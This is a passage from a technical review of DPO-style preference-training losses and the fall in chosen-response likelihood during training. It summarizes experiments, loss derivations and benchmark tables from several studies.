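Imitation also spreads the model's probability widely. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call supervised losses mode-covering, because the KL divergence above becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to responses that are common in $q$. If half of the chosen responses are short lists and half are long essays, the training target is an even mixture of the two, even if judges much prefer the essays. Tajwar and colleagues argue that losses that lower the probability of some responses, such as DPO, are mode-seeking and can concentrate on a few kinds of good answer.

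DPO-Positive penalizes the model only when the probability of a chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model. If the reference model would almost never have written the response, restoring that probability doesn't teach the model to write it. The penalty should therefore do little to push a good model toward weak text. However, it can stop the model from moving away from such text, even when moving away would be right, as in the example above.

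Cal-DPO is closer to the supervised term in this respect, because its fixed target for the chosen response is above the reference level whether a strong or a weak model wrote the text.

### Supervised training on the chosen responses alone

The most direct test of the imitation argument is to remove the preference loss and train only on the chosen responses. Pang, Zhu and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback as a control for MixDPO. The training lowered Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 3.73% to 0.27% and its raw win rate from 10.19% to 1.74%, or from 82 wins in 805 comparisons to 14.

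Mistral-7B's win rate instead rose slightly, from 2.39 to 2.86 length-controlled and from 1.24 to 2.61 raw, or from 10 wins to 21. The table's DPO and SimPO rows match the main results, which confirms which figures belong to which model, although the headings can be read the other way round. So supervised training on these responses eliminated nearly all of one model's wins and may have helped the other a little.

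Pang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's chosen responses are poorly suited to supervised training because the dataset's creators intended it for preference learning. That can't easily explain a score as low as 0.27. The Llama model had received only supervised chat training and was much weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while GPT-4 had rated each chosen response the best of four. A model that imitated these responses well should win about as often as they would. Nobody has measured how often they would win, but 14 wins in 805 seems too few.

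Adding the rejected responses to the training text hardly changed the outcome. Compared with training on the chosen responses alone, Llama's raw win rate fell by four wins to 1.24%, and Mistral's fell by six wins to 1.86%. If the quality of the text were the main problem, adding worse text should have had a clearer effect.

The learning rate may also help explain the control's result. The control followed a public training recipe, but the paper doesn't give its learning rate. The starting models had gone through supervised training at 0.00002, 20 times the rate MixDPO used on Llama-3-8B. If the control used a similar rate, it changed the model far more than a supervised term inside DPO would, so it is a poor guide to how much an anchored model drifts.

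D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran a better-designed version of this test. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, keeping about 29,000 to 32,000 pairs in each:

- In the first, both responses came from UltraFeedback itself, so other models had written them, mostly weaker ones.
- In the second, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one.
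- In the third, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the rejected response and GPT-4 Turbo revised it as lightly as possible to make the chosen one.
- In the fourth, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the rejected response and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new chosen one from scratch.

They trained the model on each dataset in separate runs of 18 passes, one with supervised training on the chosen responses and one with each of several preference losses, including their own APO-zero and APO-down. Their main test, MixEval-Hard, consists of difficult questions with known answers. The first figure in each cell below is the change in MixEval-Hard score, averaged over all 18 checkpoints and two versions of the test. The second is the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over the two checkpoints that did best on MixEval-Hard.

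| Author of the chosen text | Supervised only | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | −0.6 / −22.3 | +1.1 / +2.9 | −0.4 / −2.4 | +2.1 / +2.4 |
| The model itself | +0.8 / +1.3 | +1.6 / +5.0 | +1.1 / +5.5 | +2.3 / +7.6 |
| The model, revised by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0 / −0.5 | +0.5 / +2.7 | +3.7 / +5.1 | −4.4 / −6.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +1.6 / +7.0 | −5.7 / −2.9 | −7.4 / +0.9 | −6.2 / +1.9 |

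The supervised column is the clearest evidence for the imitation argument, because supervised training doesn't use the rejected responses and only the chosen text changes. Chat win rates fell by 22.3 points with text from mostly weaker models, barely changed with the model's own text, and rose by 7.0 points with text from GPT-4 Turbo. The changes on MixEval-Hard were too small to show a clear difference between the sources, since a single score on the 988-question version has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

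Most of the 22-point drop may instead have come from the model failing to end its answers, which a judge would penalize whatever their style. After supervised training on UltraFeedback's responses, its answers were longer by 12,669 characters on average. The researchers had cut every training response to 512 tokens, roughly 2,000 characters of English, so the model can't have learned this length by imitation and was probably failing to stop. The same problem appeared after training on the revised responses. Answers grew by 6,108 characters, although the researchers had discarded any revision that changed the length too much. This may be why training on text that should be better than the model's own brought no gain on chat. A similar failure would also explain Llama-3-8B's 14 wins in the control by Pang, Zhu and colleagues, but they report no answer lengths for it.

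AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent, so part of the gain from training on its text may come from the judge rewarding a style similar to its own.

### Matching the loss to the quality of the data

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues criticize earlier anchored losses because none of them can lower the chosen response's probability when the model already writes better answers. They call their alternative Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) and define two versions:

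$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\beta r_w) + \sigma(\beta r_l)$$

$$L_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\beta r_w) - \sigma\big(\beta(r_w - r_l)\big)$$

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and independently lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. APO-zero is meant for cases where the chosen responses are better than the model's own, and APO-down for cases where they are worse.

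Let $s(z) = \sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$, which peaks at 1/4 when $z$ is zero and shrinks in both directions. With $m = \beta(r_w - r_l)$ as before, the weights on raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one are

$$\text{APO-zero:}\quad W_w = \beta\, s(\beta r_w), \qquad W_l = \beta\, s(\beta r_l)$$

$$\text{APO-down:}\quad W_w = \beta\,\big[s(m) - s(\beta r_w)\big], \qquad W_l = \beta\, s(m)$$

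At the start of training with a $\beta$ of 0.1, APO-zero gives both responses a weight of 0.025, while APO-down gives the chosen response a weight of zero and the rejected one 0.025. For the pair used earlier, with log-ratios of −2 and −10, APO-zero's weights are 0.025 for the chosen response and 0.020 for the rejected one. APO-down's are −0.003 and 0.021, so it lowers the probability of the chosen response.

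APO-zero anchors weakly, with a chosen weight in this example about 1.3 times the rejected one, compared with 6 times for DPO-Positive. The anchor also weakens as the chosen response's log-ratio falls, and at −50 the chosen weight would be 0.0007. On 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, APO-zero produced the highest implicit rewards for both responses, as its designers intended, and APO-down produced the lowest. DPO's rewards stayed close to APO-zero's early in training and then moved toward APO-down's.

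Two of the four cases in the table fit the rule. With text from mostly weaker models, APO-down beat APO-zero by 2.5 points on MixEval-Hard and 4.8 on chat. With revised text, APO-zero won by 8 and 11 points, far more than noise could produce. This is the best evidence that whether to push up the chosen responses can depend on the dataset.

For training on the model's own text, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues name APO-zero as the best loss, but that holds only for its best checkpoint. Averaged over training, APO-down was ahead on both versions of MixEval-Hard and on chat. The fourth dataset contradicts the rule. GPT-4 Turbo's answers are much better than the model's, so APO-zero should have done well, but it lowered the MixEval-Hard score by 7.4 points, and DPO and APO-down did almost as badly. The researchers attribute this to the many irrelevant differences between two independently written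 answers, which a preference loss will fit as readily as the relevant ones. The chosen and rejected responses in that dataset had a token overlap of 24%, compared with 43% for the revised pairs.

Real datasets mix good and bad chosen responses, so no single version of the loss suits every pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose scoring each pair with a reward model and using the scores to pick the version, but they didn't test this.

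### On-policy and off-policy pairs

When the chosen response is the best of several samples from the model, the supervised term trains the model to imitate the better answers it already writes. As long as the judge is right, these answers are at least as good as the model's average answer, so imitating them is safe, but it can't teach the model anything it never writes.

Tajwar and colleagues tested when imitation is enough by comparing DPO with supervised training on the preferred responses. In one synthetic task, the best response was the shortest, which the starting model rarely produced, and DPO did much better. In another, the best response was of average length for the dataset, which was already typical of the model, and the two methods did about equally well. DPO also raised reward-model scores more than supervised training did on two realistic datasets, with models of 1.4 and 7 billion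 parameters. On-policy sampling helped in the same circumstances as lowering the likelihood of rejected responses, as DPO does. Combining the two worked best in tasks where the best responses were far from what the starting model usually produced.

Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses for the smaller model but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback prompts, where the responses came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They think the rise depends on model capacity and on how different the two responses are. Xiao and colleagues had seen the chosen reward fall under DPO on UltraFeedback with a related starting model. Where DPO already raises the probability of the chosen responses, a supervised anchor term has no drop to prevent, and its remaining effect is to pull the trained model toward the style of the models that wrote them.

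Other studies vary the quality of the chosen responses under plain DPO and disagree about how much it matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) varied the chosen and rejected responses one at a time and found that performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen response. It also argues that DPO is close to supervised training on the chosen responses when those responses stay fixed and the model keeps generating new rejected ones. If so, some of the imitation attributed to anchors occurs without them.

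*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports contrary evidence. DPO with chosen responses from the small model Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct improved the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model as much as the original Tülu 3 preference data did, with an average score 0.4 points higher, although the original data's chosen responses were of much higher quality. Chosen responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised accuracy on GSM8K by 5.5 points, although that model is worse at GSM8K than the model being trained. Imitating a weaker solver would not by itself be expected to raise accuracy, so DPO must have learned from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

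Pang, Zhu and colleagues ran DPO on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same rating, either both high or both low. Training on the high-rated pairs gave a lower raw win rate than training on the low-rated pairs for Llama-3-8B (6.34 against 7.58) and a higher one for Mistral-7B (2.42 against 1.93), but neither gap is larger than sampling error. With so little data and no real preference between the responses, the test could only have detected a large effect.

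Kim and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's chosen responses with the best of several samples from the model itself, as scored by a reward model. Starting from the supervised version of Tülu 3, DPO on the new pairs beat DPO on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round, with chosen responses sampled from the improved model, beat the first round in 52.1% of comparisons and DPO on the original pairs in 58.6%. The 58.6% figure reflects both better data and an extra round of training. The comparisons also seem to rely on reward-model scores, which favours models trained on responses that a reward model picked.

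Their theory suggests that higher-quality chosen answers help most when the model is far from the target. In their toy problem, a response is a single number, and its reward falls with the squared distance from a target. When the model is far from the target, choosing the best of several samples strengthens the gradient and increases the curvature of the loss, both of which speed up learning. When the model is close, the same choice reduces the curvature by at least a quarter compared with ordinary sampling.

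### Measured and inferred drift

Experiments show that supervised training on other models' text can change chat scores a great deal, and that anchors raise the likelihood of chosen responses. Cho and colleagues' KL curves also show that a supervised term doesn't keep a model near its reference. None of these experiments varies the source of the chosen text while training with DPO+NLL, DPO-Positive or Cal-DPO, so it is an inference that anchored models come to write like the models that produced UltraFeedback's responses, and that they lose chat comparisons for this reason.

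The closest substitute is a comparison between two datasets in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the rejected responses. GPT-4 Turbo produced the chosen responses by revising the rejected ones in one dataset and writing new answers in the other. Switching from revisions to new answers lowered APO-zero's score by 11 points on MixEval-Hard and 4 on chat. DPO dropped 6 points on each, so much of the drop isn't specific to anchored losses. Supervised training improved with the same switch, which suggests that adding a supervised term to DPO might help on the data where the preference losses did worst.

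A proper test would train DPO with and without the supervised term on the same prompts and rejected responses, taking the chosen responses in turn from a weaker model, the model itself and a stronger model. If imitation explains the poor chat results, DPO+NLL should do worse than DPO with the weaker model's responses and match or beat it with the stronger model's. If the supervised term instead outweighs the preference signal, as the low ranking accuracy that Im and colleagues measured would suggest, using a stronger model's responses should narrow the gap much less.

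## Whether a higher chosen likelihood means a better model

Keeping up the probability of the chosen responses is worthwhile only if that probability has something to do with the quality of what the model writes. Let $u(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The average quality of the model's answers to that prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,u(x,y)$$

When answers are one word long, the chosen response can hold most of the probability, so lowering its probability directly changes what the model outputs. But if a response is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. The model will practically never write it, whether training doubles or halves that probability. The likelihood of a long chosen response therefore indicates model quality only to the extent that the likelihoods of other good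 responses change in the same direction.

### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They produced both kinds in a very simple setting, where the model had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. They first gave the model brief supervised training on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

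| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable gains by other meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In every row, some of the probability went to harmless variants of the same word, with different capitalization or a leading space. When the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained probability.

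The explanation lies in how the network's last layer scores tokens. The model summarizes the text so far in a vector, called the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the score of any token whose vector points that way.

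A made-up one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. The direction from "Never" to "No" is +0.5, which also points toward "Yes". A step of +0.5 changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +0.5, −0.5 and −0.75. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as DPO requires, but "Yes" gains the most.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

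$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

In the gradient analysis, DPO made the chosen response less probable when $C$, the cross-effect between the two responses, exceeded $A$, the effect of a push on the chosen response itself. CHES roughly estimates $C - A$ by setting a group of coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, to 1.

The CHES score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from five points in the CHES ranking. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in sets with higher scores, and rose in sets with low scores. Edit distance, which measures how much text two responses share, did not predict displacement. This suggests that shared text is not the main cause of displacement on UltraFeedback, though it could still be on pairs of near-identical mathematical solutions. Pairs with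 long rejected responses also tend to score high, because almost all the inner products are positive and a longer response adds more of them.

### Refusals that disappeared during refusal training

The best evidence that displacement can do damage comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

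DPO on these pairs was meant to increase refusals but reduced them. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drops. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and the chosen refusals became less likely during training.

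Adding a supervised term to the loss prevented the drop in refusal rate, but filtering the pairs worked better. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose more than it did with the supervised term. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. DPO also worked properly on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a range of other models.

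Filtering and anchoring don't quite address the same problem. The filter tends to remove pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply, and to keep pairs with one of each, which are the ones that teach refusal. The supervised term was applied to all the pairs, including those in which both responses comply with a harmful request. In those pairs the chosen response is harmful too, and the supervised term trains the model to write it. The comparison also lacks a run with the supervised term on the filtered pairs, which would have shown whether anchoring improves on filtering alone.

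One result does not fit the displacement explanation well. Razin and colleagues also trained on the two-refusal pairs and the two-compliance pairs separately, and the refusal rate dropped in both cases. Displacement explains the drop with two refusals, since refusals lost probability and compliance gained it. But with two compliant responses, compliant text lost probability, so refusals should have become more common. A fall in the chosen likelihood evidently shows that probability is shifting, but not in which direction.

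Razin and colleagues themselves suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record, and may not need correcting. The chat results mentioned earlier are consistent with this, since removing high-CHES pairs from UltraFeedback gave lower win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than training on all the pairs.

### A fall concentrated in a few tokens

One token can account for most of a large fall in a response's log-probability. Im and colleagues measured each token's log-ratio after DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10.

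Their counts for two other models give a rough estimate of how much these outliers contribute to the net fall in log-probability. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, outliers were 4.9% of tokens and accounted for about 68% of the fall. On OLMo-7B-SFT, they were 1.8% of tokens and accounted for about the same share. Part of this concentration is built into the method, because outliers are defined as the tokens that fell furthest, but it is still striking.

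When the fall in a chosen response's log-probability is concentrated on a few tokens, it may hardly affect what the model writes. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.01 and its log-ratio is −10. The response loses 10 units of log-probability, but only one percentage point of probability moves at that position. If the token had started at 0.90, the response would lose the same 10 units, but the model would have almost stopped using that token. Im and colleagues see this concentration on a few tokens as the reason DPO can improve a model's answers while making the chosen responses less likely.

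They also argue that improbable tokens dominate the gradient, because each token's contribution has its probability in the denominator. The effect is real but smaller than that suggests. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so a token with probability near zero gets about 20 times the gradient of a token at 0.95, rather than millions of times.

### Holding the pair's total steady

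Im and colleagues base the penalty they add to DPO and SimPO on an argument about unseen responses. If the chosen and rejected responses together lose probability, other responses must gain it, and nobody can check which ones. Holding the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses at its reference level keeps the total probability of all other responses unchanged.

In the earlier three-response example, the chosen and rejected responses started at 0.40 and 0.30, a total of 0.70. The bad update moved them to 0.30 and 0.05, halving the total, and the good update moved them to 0.60 and 0.20, raising it to 0.80. The penalty is the squared logarithm of the new total divided by the old, so before weighting it is 0.480 for the bad update and 0.018 for the good one. With a weight of 0.1, the DPO loss plus the penalty is 0.669 after the bad update and 0.655 after the good one, so the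 good update now has the lower loss.

Whole-response probabilities are far too small and too sensitive to length to work on real text, so the penalty uses geometric means of token probabilities instead. These make the penalty stable, but the sum of two geometric means isn't the probability of any event, and holding it steady doesn't guarantee that the total probability of unseen responses stays the same. The penalty therefore only mildly anchors the average token probability, and it does so for both responses at once. If the sum has fallen, the penalty pushes up the probability of the rejected response as well as the chosen one.

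The anchor is also weak at the settings they chose for N-DPO, their length-normalized DPO with the penalty. For Mistral, those settings are a $\beta$ of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1. If the responses in the pair with log-ratios of −2 and −10 are each 200 tokens long, and the reference model gave both an average token probability of 0.5, the penalty's push on the chosen response is about 0.6% of the preference loss's push. The penalty's push grows as the responses drift further.

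The table uses the study's figures to compare the drop in token likelihood with the quality of each model. Its columns give the mean log-ratio per token, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change on seven tests of knowledge and common sense. N-SimPO is SimPO with the penalty.

| Loss | Mistral: per token | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: tests | OLMo: per token | OLMo: win rate | OLMo: tests |
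|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.30 | 23.66 | −2.80 | −0.16 | 8.96 | −1.58 |
| N-DPO | −0.48 | 25.48 | −0.98 | −0.38 | 9.88 | +0.72 |
| SimPO | −0.93 | 26.34 | −3.27 | −0.06 | 5.15 | −0.73 |
| N-SimPO | −0.81 | 26.05 | −3.41 | −0.06 | 8.70 | −4.81 |

On Mistral, win rates were higher when the likelihood of the chosen tokens fell further. N-DPO was designed to prevent displacement, but it lowered the average likelihood of those tokens more than DPO did on both models, probably because its tuned learning rate was about three times DPO's. It still scored better than DPO on chat and knowledge tests.

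These figures need some caution because Im and colleagues don't specify whether the token counts cover only chosen responses, and a lower average would be desirable if it came from rejected ones. The comparison also covers only four losses on two models.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are closer to what the theory predicts. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell under DPO and stayed about level under N-DPO, and N-DPO had the higher win rate. N-DPO also raised the average on the seven tests by 3.04 points, while DPO lowered it by 3.25. N-SimPO raised that average by 3.69 points, compared with 1.14 for SimPO, but did slightly worse than SimPO on chat. DPO+NLL and DPO-Positive had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO in the same study, so keeping the chosen likelihood up can't by itself explain why N-DPO did better.

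### Exchanging margin for likelihood

It would be useful to have a dial that changes the chosen likelihood and little else. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, come close to providing one. They multiply the rejected log-ratio in the DPO loss by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\text{DPO-Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - f\,r_l)\big)$$

If both log-ratios fall by the same amount $d$, the quantity in the sigmoid falls by $\beta(1-f)d$ and the loss rises. In plain DPO, where $f$ is 1, the loss doesn't change. The weight on raising the chosen response is $1/f$ times the weight on lowering the rejected one, so an $f$ of 0.95 is a very light anchor and an $f$ of 0.5 a moderate one.

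Values of $f$ above 1 do the reverse, and training can then reduce the loss just by making both responses less probable. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with an $f$ of 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

The theorem compares one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO. In the notation used earlier, $B$ is the effect of a push on the rejected response itself. Relative to DPO, DPO-Shift raises the chosen log-ratio by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,C$ and changes the gap between the responses by an amount proportional to $(1-f)(C-B)$, so the gap is smaller than under DPO whenever $B$ is larger than $C$.

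On held-out UltraFeedback pairs with the supervised Llama-3-8B model, Yang and colleagues found that $C$ was positive in 71.4% of pairs and $C-B$ was negative in 81.7%. Lowering $f$ therefore raises the chosen likelihood but reduces the margin in about 53% of pairs. It improves both in about 18% and worsens both in about 29%. The trade-off they call fundamental thus holds on average but not in every pair.

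They then trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on UltraFeedback with many values of $f$. Models trained with lower values assigned more probability to the chosen responses but ranked fewer held-out pairs correctly. The table gives MT-Bench scores, judged by GPT-4o, for some of the runs.

| Value of f | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
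| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| 0.6 | 6.169 | 6.331 |
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| Starting model | 5.64 | 5.88 |

In the DPO-Shift rows, a higher chosen likelihood did not mean a better model. Scores fall toward the bottom of the rows as the chosen likelihood rises, and every fixed value of 0.75 or less scored below DPO on both models. Scores show no clear pattern between 0.8 and 1. Llama's score drops by 0.3 between 0.9 and 0.95 and recovers slightly at 1, which gives some idea of the noise in a benchmark with 80 questions.

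Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO-Shift beats DPO when $f$ is close to 1. The benchmark scores support this only weakly. They tried 16 settings per model, including schedules that change $f$ during training. Seven settings beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen. With that many attempts, a few should beat DPO by chance.

They also report perplexity on held-out chosen responses, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. This is just the chosen likelihood in another form, though they treat a lower value as a sign of a better model. Perplexity was 4.475 with an $f$ of 0.95 and 18.996 with DPO. With the same $f$, the MT-Bench score was slightly below DPO's for Llama and identical for Qwen. The log-probability of chosen responses therefore differed by an average of about 1.4 per token, or nearly 290 over a 200-token response, with no visible difference in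 quality.

In a separate test, a Llama model compared answers from DPO-Shift and DPO, and it favoured DPO-Shift when $f$ was near 1. However, the judge was given the dataset's reference answer and told to consider how close each answer was to it. This gives an advantage to a loss that moves the model toward the chosen responses.

### Damage from training too long

The results change when training makes several passes over the data. RLHF normally uses a KL divergence penalty to keep the model near its reference, and DPO is derived from this penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a more general measure, built from a function $f$ of the ratio $t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (unrelated to the $f$ in DPO-Shift). The resulting loss has the same form as DPO's, with the derivative $f'(t)$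 in place of the log-ratio.

The function's derivative must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, or the loss no longer follows from the RLHF problem. To resist displacement, the function must also have its minimum at $t \geq 1$.

The second condition arises because the same loss also solves a flawed version of the RLHF problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the data. If some response outside the data earns at least as much reward as those in it, which is almost always plausible, the solution to the flawed problem puts every response in the data at or below $c$ times its reference probability. Here $c$ is the location of the function's minimum, which for DPO is $1/e$, or about 0.37. A function with its minimum at 1 removes this reason for the probabilities to fall, but Pipano and colleagues prove only that the condition is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

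Their choice, $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, gives a loss they call SquaredPO:

$$L_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w e^{-r_w} - r_l e^{-r_l})\big)$$

They describe it as DPO with a $\beta$ that adapts to each response. When a chosen response loses probability, its factor $e^{-r_w}$ grows, and training pushes harder to raise that probability again.

SquaredPO also stops training on a pair early, which may matter as much and may largely explain why it limits displacement. Suppose the chosen response hasn't moved and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −6. At the $\beta$ of 0.01 used in the experiments, the quantity inside SquaredPO's sigmoid is then about 24, so the loss is practically zero and training on that pair has ended. The quantity inside DPO's sigmoid is only 0.06, so training on the pair has barely begun.

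Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts using LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters. They made four passes over about 93,000 pairs. They also included χPO, an earlier loss of the same family whose function has its minimum at 0.57. The first three columns give the percentage of held-out summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the starting model's, and the last two give benchmark scores after one pass.

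| Loss | One pass | Two passes | Four passes | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.8 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 29.6 | 7.925 |
| χPO | 51.2 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 29.3 | 7.900 |
| SquaredPO | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.0 | 29.2 | 7.924 |

After one pass, SquaredPO had reduced the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood and removed the most extreme drops, but none of its scores were better than DPO's. After four passes, the DPO model was clearly worse than the model it started from, and the likelihood of its chosen responses had fallen much further. Of the chosen responses whose likelihood fell in the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

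A large and continuing fall in likelihood accompanied a loss of quality, but the experiment can't show that the fall caused it, because longer training with DPO also changes the model in other ways. SquaredPO held steady, but its win rate of 51% after four passes means that its summaries were only about as good as the starting model's, as one would expect from a loss that soon stops changing the model. Pipano and colleagues used DPO's standard settings for SquaredPO, so it might do better with tuning.

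### Collapse when many responses compete

The clearest benefit of an anchor since the original mathematics experiment comes from Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*. They train on a whole group of good and bad responses to each prompt instead of one pair. They tested four ways of doing so:

- All-Pairs averages the DPO loss over every combination of a good and a bad response.
- Margin compares the average implicit rewards of the two groups.
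- Softmax compares each good response with all the bad ones combined.
- MPO raises the share of the good responses in a softmax over the whole group.

All four depend only on differences between implicit rewards so, as with DPO, the loss does not change if the implicit reward of every response in the group falls by the same amount.

Leng and colleagues normally add a supervised term, averaged over tokens, with a weight of 1. They also divide the log-ratios by length, so the supervised term's strength relative to the preference loss doesn't depend on response length. For a single pair at their $\beta$ of 5, the supervised term starts at 40% of the preference loss's weight on the chosen response. In the original mathematics experiment, it started at about 10% for a 200-token solution.

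The test of the term used Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on mathematics problems. Solutions were sampled from the model during training and sorted by whether the final answer was right. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Loss | Without supervised term | With supervised term |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (one pair) | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| All-Pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| Margin | 46.6 | 47.6 |
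| MPO | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Softmax | 44.1 | 47.3 |

The supervised term raised all five averages, by 0.7 to 3.2 points. Of the 30 benchmark scores behind these averages, 24 went up, five went down and one stayed the same. Supervised training on the correct solutions without a preference loss reached 43.1, so the gain comes from combining the two.

Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run, picked on the same mathematics tasks. This hides much of the anchor's benefit, because several runs without the supervised term improved at first and then collapsed, while the runs with it improved steadily. Comparing the runs at the end of training would presumably have shown larger gaps.

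Leng and colleagues found the same in experiments on fixed data from other models, where adding the term improved the average on non-mathematical benchmarks for both models they tested. Anchors have mostly done badly with text from other models, but here a reward model had picked the eight best of many responses, and the text seems to have been worth imitating. Supervised training on it alone raised the overall average of three starting models from 27.9 to 29.8, from 39.0 to 42.7 and from 47.3 to 52.2, though it lowered their IFEval scores by between 4 and 7 points.

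### When chosen likelihood is a useful guide

The chosen likelihood predicts quality best when few answers are acceptable and the chosen response resembles most of them, as with refusals and correct solutions sampled from the model itself. In these cases, other acceptable answers tend to gain or lose probability together with the chosen one, and much of the remaining probability belongs to wrong or harmful answers. An open-ended chat prompt has many good answers that look nothing like the chosen response, so a model can shift probability toward them while the chosen response becomes less likely.

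Even in favourable cases, a higher chosen likelihood helps only if the chosen response is good. When both answers in a pair are harmful, or the chosen one is worse than the model's own, raising the chosen likelihood moves the model toward worse responses.

A steep fall in chosen likelihood that continues over several passes through the data is a reasonable warning sign, but no fixed threshold separates harmless from harmful falls. SimPO on Mistral lowered the average token's log-probability by 0.93 and had the highest length-controlled win rate of the losses tested on that model. Comparing likelihoods makes more sense between checkpoints from the same run than between models trained with different losses, because those models can differ by hundreds of units of log-probability and write equally good answers.

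Sampling answers is a more direct check than calculating likelihoods. In the refusal experiment, the damage was already visible on the training prompts, so generating responses to a few hundred of them and counting the refusals would have revealed it.

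## Sensitivity to the anchor's weight and other training settings

Most chat results for anchored losses come from a single anchor weight, so a poor score may be due to that weight rather than to the anchor itself. A few studies vary the weight, remove the supervised term from losses that normally include it, or tune an anchored loss over as many settings as DPO. In these studies, a very light supervised term does no visible harm to chat quality, but a heavy one harms it greatly.

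### A sweep of the supervised weight on chat data

Yuan and colleagues tested DPO with a supervised term as a baseline for their own method, HyPO. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. HyPO's loss is

$$L_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}))\big)$$

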